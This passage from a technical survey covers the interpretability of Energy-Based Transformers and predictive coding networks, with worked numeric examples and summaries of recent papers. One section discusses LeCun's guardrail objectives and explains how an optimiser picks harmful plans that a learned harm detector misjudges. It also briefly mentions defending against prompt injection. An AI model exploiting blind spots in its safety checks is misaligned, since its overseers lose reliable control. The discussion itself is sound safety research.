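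Because of symmetry, a small, sustained push on entry 3 of the state near a minimum moves entry 7 exactly as far as the same push on entry 7 moves entry 3, so causal tests of this kind can't show which entry depends on the other.

### What a low energy leaves unexplained

In the four-unit network, "this state has the lowest energy" is a complete explanation because anyone can check the six pairs. In an Energy-Based Transformer, the same statement doesn't explain why a transformer with millions of weights gave that candidate a low energy. Explaining that requires finding circuits in a feedforward network and in its gradient, which determines where the candidate moves.

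The energy value itself also has limited meaning, because training doesn't determine how energies compare between contexts. The training loss depends only on where the gradient steps end, and adding any amount to the energy that depends only on the context leaves those steps unchanged. Gladstone and colleagues found lower energies for predictable words such as "the" than for words such as "problem" in their example sentences, which is useful to know, but the training method doesn't guarantee this pattern.

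It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is at a minimum. Gladstone and colleagues could use only two or three steps before training became unstable. Suppose the candidate $\hat{y}$ is a single number that starts at 0, the right answer is 1, and training always takes three steps of size 0.1. With the energy $(\hat{y} - c)^2$, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to $c$, so three steps cover 49% of it. Training could then settle on $c = 2.05$, because the third step ends at 1. The energy would be lowest at 2.05, which is a wrong answer, so a researcher who studied only the landscape would misread the network. Varying the number of steps during training discourages this, because two steps would end at 0.74 and four at 1.21. A misplaced minimum may be why extra steps brought no benefit in the model trained with a fixed number.

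Smoothing can also remove the rival minima that a researcher hopes to find. If 1 and −1 are equally good answers, a bowl-shaped energy has its lowest point between them, at 0. Gladstone and colleagues found that their models often produced a blurred image when a caption, such as one about a giraffe with a long neck, fit hundreds of different photographs. They attribute the blur to the landscape merging the separate answers.

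A model can also give a low energy to a bad candidate by mistake. In models trained on little data, choosing the lowest-energy candidate out of ten sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two, probably because a wider search is more likely to find such an error. This problem shrank as training data increased.

### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that systems built around explicit objectives would be easier to control. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the phrase in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he contrasted such systems with large language models. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make objective-driven systems safe by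 construction, and compares this to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe how such a system would work. A world model predicts what each action would lead to. A person specifies the desired outcome, and an optimisation procedure searches for actions that achieve it. A guardrail could be a further term in the cost of each plan:

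$$\text{cost} = \text{distance from the goal} + \lambda \times \text{predicted harm},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts. LeCun contrasts this with correcting a language model through examples, where there is always a long tail of questions that the examples don't cover. A guardrail term would apply to every plan, however unusual the request, and a person could change it without retraining the rest. Engineers could also test the world model, the objective and the search separately.

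This argument is about objectives that people choose, so it doesn't automatically extend to learned energies. LeCun himself describes a good learned energy as low around the training data and higher elsewhere. Such an energy measures resemblance to the data, so it would also be low for common falsehoods and typical malicious code.

Even an objective that a person chose usually depends on learned parts. Penalising predicted harm, for example, requires a network that recognises harm, and the search will favour plans that the network misjudges. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 plans are harmful shortcuts that the network mistakes for safe ones. If those 10 score best on the objective, the system will choose one of them every time. The low-energy errors in Energy-Based Transformers are a minor example of the same problem. They became rarer with more data, which gives LeCun's side some support, but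 nobody in those experiments was trying to cause them.

A language model could offer a more direct test. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest adding a term to NRGPT's energy that steers the model away from undesirable answers. They expect this to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) better than current models do, but leave the experiment to future work. They also warn that when NRGPT updates all its tokens in parallel, its energy does not reliably signal when to stop. Updating the tokens one at a time would restore the guarantee, but would give up the parallel processing that makes transformers fast.

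## Predictive coding networks

The energy of a predictive coding network is a sum of squared errors with one term for each unit, so a researcher can see which parts of the network contribute to the total. However, in many of these networks every error is zero by the time the network gives its answer.

### Activities and errors

Each unit carries two quantities. Its activity $a$ is its current value, and its error $\varepsilon$ is the gap between that value and the prediction $\mu$ that a neighbouring layer makes of it:

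$$\varepsilon^\ell = a^\ell - \mu^\ell.$$

If each layer predicts the next, lowering the sum of squared errors gives the update

$$\Delta a^\ell = -\gamma\left(\varepsilon^\ell - \Big(\frac{\partial \mu^{\ell+1}}{\partial a^\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} \varepsilon^{\ell+1}\right).$$

The first term moves an activity towards the value the previous layer predicts for it, and the second moves it towards a value that would better predict the next layer.

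Take a chain with an input $x = 1$, one hidden unit $z$ and an output $y$, with both weights equal to 1. The prediction for $z$ is $x$, and the prediction for $y$ is $z$, so the energy is

$$E = \tfrac12 (z - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 (y - z)^2.$$

If $y$ is free, the chain settles at $z = 1$ and $y = 1$, with no error anywhere. In training, the researcher holds $y$ at the correct answer, say 3. Training usually starts from a forward pass, so $z$ is 1 at first and the whole error of 2 is at the output. With $\gamma = 0.25$, $z$ moves to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and eventually settles at 2. The error is then 1 on each side of $z$, and the energy has fallen from 2 to 1. Training adjusts the weights only after $z$ has settled, changing each weight according to the activity at one end and the error at the other.

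### When settling changes nothing

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues prove the equivalence mentioned earlier in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022). If predictions run from input to output and the output is free, the network settles at the values of an ordinary forward pass. No layer follows the output, so only its own error acts on it, and it moves until that error is zero. The layer before it then receives no error from the output, so it also settles at the value predicted for it. The same argument applies to each earlier layer.

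Researchers can therefore skip the settling and apply probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis unchanged. Predictive coding may have produced different weights from standard training, but the network uses them as a conventionally trained network would.

Settling does matter during training. It also matters when someone holds units other than the input fixed, when the network has cycles, or when the network runs against the direction of its predictions. Van Zwol and colleagues call the last case "backwards testing". For example, a researcher can hold a classifier's label fixed and let the network settle on an image. A network that predicts images from labels can also classify an image by settling. In practice, neither method works better than a network run in the direction of its predictions.

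Generative networks can also learn without labels. The researcher fixes the bottom layer to the data, and the layers above settle on a description from which the network can predict the data. The network resembles an autoencoder that encodes by settling. As in other settling networks, the intermediate states are steps in a search, here for that description.

A researcher can also let the input change while the network settles. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024), the network alters an image as it lowers its energy. It can change an adversarial image, one modified to fool a classifier, so that a feedforward network classifies it correctly. Subtracting the image it was given from the altered image shows what the network changed.

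### Evidence from both directions

With both ends held, a settled activity is a compromise. For linear networks, Millidge and colleagues derive the formula

$$a^\ell = (I + W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1})^{-1}\,(W_\ell\, a^{\ell-1} + W_{\ell+1}^\top a^{\ell+1}),$$

where $W_\ell$ contains the weights that predict layer $\ell$. The first term in the second bracket brings evidence from the input side and the second from the output side. In the chain, this gives $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$.

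The hidden unit also settles at 2 if $x$ and $y$ are both 2, or if $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. A probe that reads only its activity can't distinguish these cases, but its error is 1 in the original case, 0 when both values are 2, and −1 when $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. The errors can be calculated from all the activities and weights, so they add no information, but they make the conflict easy to read. If the label is held fixed during probing, it affects every hidden layer, so a probe may also find the right class there simply because the researcher supplied it.

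Errors are less useful for locating a conflict. At equilibrium they satisfy

$$\varepsilon^\ell = \Big(\frac{\partial \mu^{\ell+1}}{\partial a^\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} \varepsilon^{\ell+1},$$

so each layer's errors depend on those of the next. If the chain had nine hidden units instead of one, the gap of 2 between its ends would become ten errors of 0.2. Each error would show that the ends disagree and in which direction, but none would identify a faulty step. In a wider network, errors can at least differ between units in a layer and so show which features are involved.

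The size of an error also depends on how strongly the network weights it. Some versions multiply each layer's squared errors by a "precision", which is high for predictions expected to be accurate. If the output error in the chain is given a precision of 3 and the hidden error stays at 1, $z$ moves to 2.5. The errors are then 1.5 at the hidden unit and 0.5 at the output, although the two ends of the chain differ by as much as before, so comparing raw errors between layers would be misleading here.

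### Errors as gradients

The equilibrium equation has the same form as the rule backpropagation uses to pass gradients from layer to layer. A gradient measures how much a small change in an activity would change the network's loss, which is a score for how wrong the output is. Millidge and colleagues prove that the settled errors approximate these gradients when the activities stay close to their forward-pass values.

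The match is usually inexact. In the chain, the gradient at $z$ has size 2, but the settled error is only 1 because settling has halved the output error. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, explains that an exact match requires the extra assumption that all the predictions stay at their forward-pass values while the activities change. Under this assumption, $z$ moves to 3 and its error is 2. Rosenbaum proves that with a step size of 1, this version is backpropagation with unnecessary steps added.

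An error can therefore be large where the input is unsurprising. Rosenbaum calculated errors in VGG-19, an image classifier with 144 million parameters, while holding its output at a chosen label. For a picture of a triceratops with the label "triceratops", the errors were largest on the animal, the most predictable part of the picture. Changing those pixels would affect the loss most.

VGG-19 gave one picture a 99.9% probability of being a carousel. When Rosenbaum held the label at "bald eagle", which was wrong, the errors became much larger overall and were concentrated on features that matter for that label, such as the bird's white head. The total error may therefore help detect a mismatch, but a map of the errors is better read as showing what affects the chosen label. These were only a few examples, and the network had learned its weights through backpropagation, so weights learned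 through predictive coding might give different maps.

When a network predicts its own input, its errors are closer to surprise in the everyday sense. *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares predicted images with the actual images in a sequence that contains anomalies, such as one digit changing into another while continuing to move in the same direction. The error in this comparison directly measures how far the new image departs from the prediction.

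### Holding a unit and removing its error

Activation patching needs care in a network that is still settling, because the patch can also change units upstream of it. Suppose the chain has two hidden units, $x \to a \to z \to y$, again with weights of 1, an input of 1 and a free output. Holding $z$ at 5 changes $y$ to 5, as expected. But $a$ also moves from 1 to 3, because the error at $z$ pushes it towards a value that would have predicted 5. In a feedforward network, the patch would leave $a$ at 1.

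*Predictive Coding beyond Correlations* (Salvatori, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) connects this to the difference between observing something and causing it. In the paper's example, intelligence affects both education and income. Learning that someone is highly educated is evidence about their intelligence, but giving a randomly chosen person more education does not change how intelligent they were. To calculate the effect of such an intervention, researchers normally delete every arrow leading into the altered variable in the causal graph.

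In a predictive coding network, errors are the only signals that travel against the arrows. Salvatori and colleagues prove that holding a unit at a fixed value and setting its error to zero has the same effect as deleting its incoming arrows. In the longer chain, $a$ then stays at 1 while $y$ still becomes 5. The proof covers any network without cycles, but networks with cycles need the more general theory of interventions discussed earlier.

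A researcher can use the same method to work out what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose $y$ equals $z$ plus an unknown background influence, and the researcher observed $z = 1$ and $y = 1.5$. The network first infers that the background influence was 0.5. The researcher then holds $z$ at 5, removes its error and keeps the background influence at 0.5, and the network predicts that $y$ would have been 5.5.

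Salvatori and colleagues first tested this on simulated data from small causal graphs that they had given to the network. The network accurately estimated the effects of interventions and the answers to "what if" questions. They then used a network of 2,000 fully connected neurons to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Removing the errors at the input raised accuracy by almost 2% on both datasets, because it made information flow from the image to the label and not back.

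In a harder test, the network had to predict how a coloured digit would have looked at a different angle. Its average squared error was 0.0008, compared with 0.001 for an earlier method, but the earlier method's results varied too much for this to be a clear improvement. The network also handled rotations of 40 degrees, which were absent from its training data, although the images became noisier.

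Training can make the network's wiring easier to read. In another experiment, Salvatori and colleagues gave the network pairs of digits in which the label described only the first digit. With penalties on cycles and unnecessary connections, training quickly removed the connections from the second digit. The network first relied on a direct link from the first digit to the label, then replaced it with a path through one hidden layer. Without the penalty on cycles, label units could learn to predict themselves without using the image, although training on wrongly labelled examples also prevented this.

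In these tests, the researchers knew what the main variables stood for. The tests did not show that a hidden unit in a trained classifier represents a cause in the world. Salvatori and colleagues also warn that several causal graphs with different implications can fit the same observations, so even a simple learned graph may have some arrows pointing the wrong way.

### From deep networks to loops

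Until recently, predictive coding worked poorly in deep networks. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), as summarised by van Zwol and colleagues, reports that a small convolutional network trained with predictive coding scored 88.0% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, close to the 89.4% it reached with backpropagation. An 18-layer network scored only 53.7%, against 93.2% with backpropagation. Error signals that start at the output can fade before they reach the early layers.

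*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) changes how the network scales its weights and signals with depth, and trains networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a 10-layer network trained on full-size ImageNet images. Its top five guesses missed the correct label 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Researchers can analyse the trained classifier as an ordinary feedforward network.

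Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, connect the last hidden layer of a shallow network back to the first. Errors travel around a loop of at most four layers, and the network can do more computation with the same layers by settling for longer. They prove that if every layer in the loop brings states closer together by at least some fixed factor, the energy has exactly one resting point. At that point every error is zero, and the activities equal those of a deep equilibrium model with the same weights.

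For a small example, let the two units in a loop predict each other:

$$\mu_1 = 0.5\,a_2, \qquad \mu_2 = 0.5\,a_1 + 3.$$

Both errors vanish only at $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 4$. Passing the prediction repeatedly around the loop from zero gives 3, 3.75 and 3.94 for $a_2$. Lowering the energy reaches the same solution through different intermediate states, so a probe of those states would give different results. With both units starting at zero and updating at once with a step size of 0.5, the first step moves $a_1$ to −0.75, away from its final value, because a negative $a_1$ would reduce the error at $a_2$.

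The errors at the end of such a run can't show whether the answer is right, because they are zero either way. They may still be informative while the network is settling, or when a researcher nudges the output towards a label, as Salvatori and Forasassi do in training.

On CIFAR-10, their best circular network reached 93.5%, compared with 92.5% for a much larger 18-layer predictive coding network. They also trained two versions on Sudoku. The standard version settles once, while the "recursive" version settles up to 32 times and receives its previous answer as an extra input each time:

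| | Standard | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.1 million | 105,000 |
| Puzzles solved in one attempt | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| Puzzles solved with 1,024 relabelled attempts | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Correlation between solving time and length of deduction | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The length of deduction is the number of rounds a conventional solver needs if it fills in every cell it can deduce in each round. The strong correlation in the standard version suggests that this version may work through deductions in order, but it could also settle more slowly on harder puzzles for some other reason. Salvatori and Forasassi did not probe the state for intermediate deductions. They chose among the relabelled attempts by how decisively the output favoured one digit in each cell, which worked almost as well as knowing which attempts were correct.

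They also trained a language model with 8.7 million parameters whose loop is a single transformer block. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 110.8, compared with 112.6 for a deep equilibrium model of the same design. After training, the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian was about 0.41, and the prediction for a typical token stopped changing after 6 to 11 passes through the loop. The methods for finding and analysing fixed points in equilibrium models should therefore work on this model, although it is far too small to show how they would perform on a leading language model.

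### Few studies of trained networks

In 2021, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* noted that there were too few deep predictive coding networks to tell whether they share a pattern found in both the brain and convolutional networks. Larger networks now exist, but there still seem to be no published studies that trace their circuits or train sparse autoencoders on them. *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) examines how classifying an image and reconstructing it interact within one network.

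The most direct test of the energy as a readable signal had a negative result. In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the energy could show when an image classifier is likely to be right. For each of ten possible classes, Cacioli held the output at that class, ran the settling process and recorded the energy. The class with the lowest energy was the answer, and the gap between the two lowest energies was the confidence.

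The network's ordinary output probabilities worked better than the energy gap. They gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 87% of the time, compared with 77%, and were more accurate (78.2% against 69.9%). Cacioli argues that the energy gap is roughly the ordinary confidence plus a term that training does not link to correctness. The experiments used one small network design, a single random seed and 1,280 test images.

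Cacioli's test may also have ended before the network settled. Over 13 steps, the average activity moved by only 0.0002 to 0.002 and the energy fell from 25.09 to 25.07. Cacioli concludes that the initial forward pass was already close to the minimum. But the activities moved about 1.2 times the size of the gradient, as they would in 13 steps at Cacioli's settings if the gradient had not shrunk at all. The steps may have been too small, in which case the test provides little evidence about the energies of settled states. Cacioli does not extend the result to networks in which settling moves the activities substantially.

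*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) draws on predictive coding theories of the brain to propose that adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory could make AI safer and more interpretable. But resembling the brain does not make a particular trained network interpretable. Predictive coding theory specifies which units carry activities and which carry errors, but researchers still have to find out what each activity represents.
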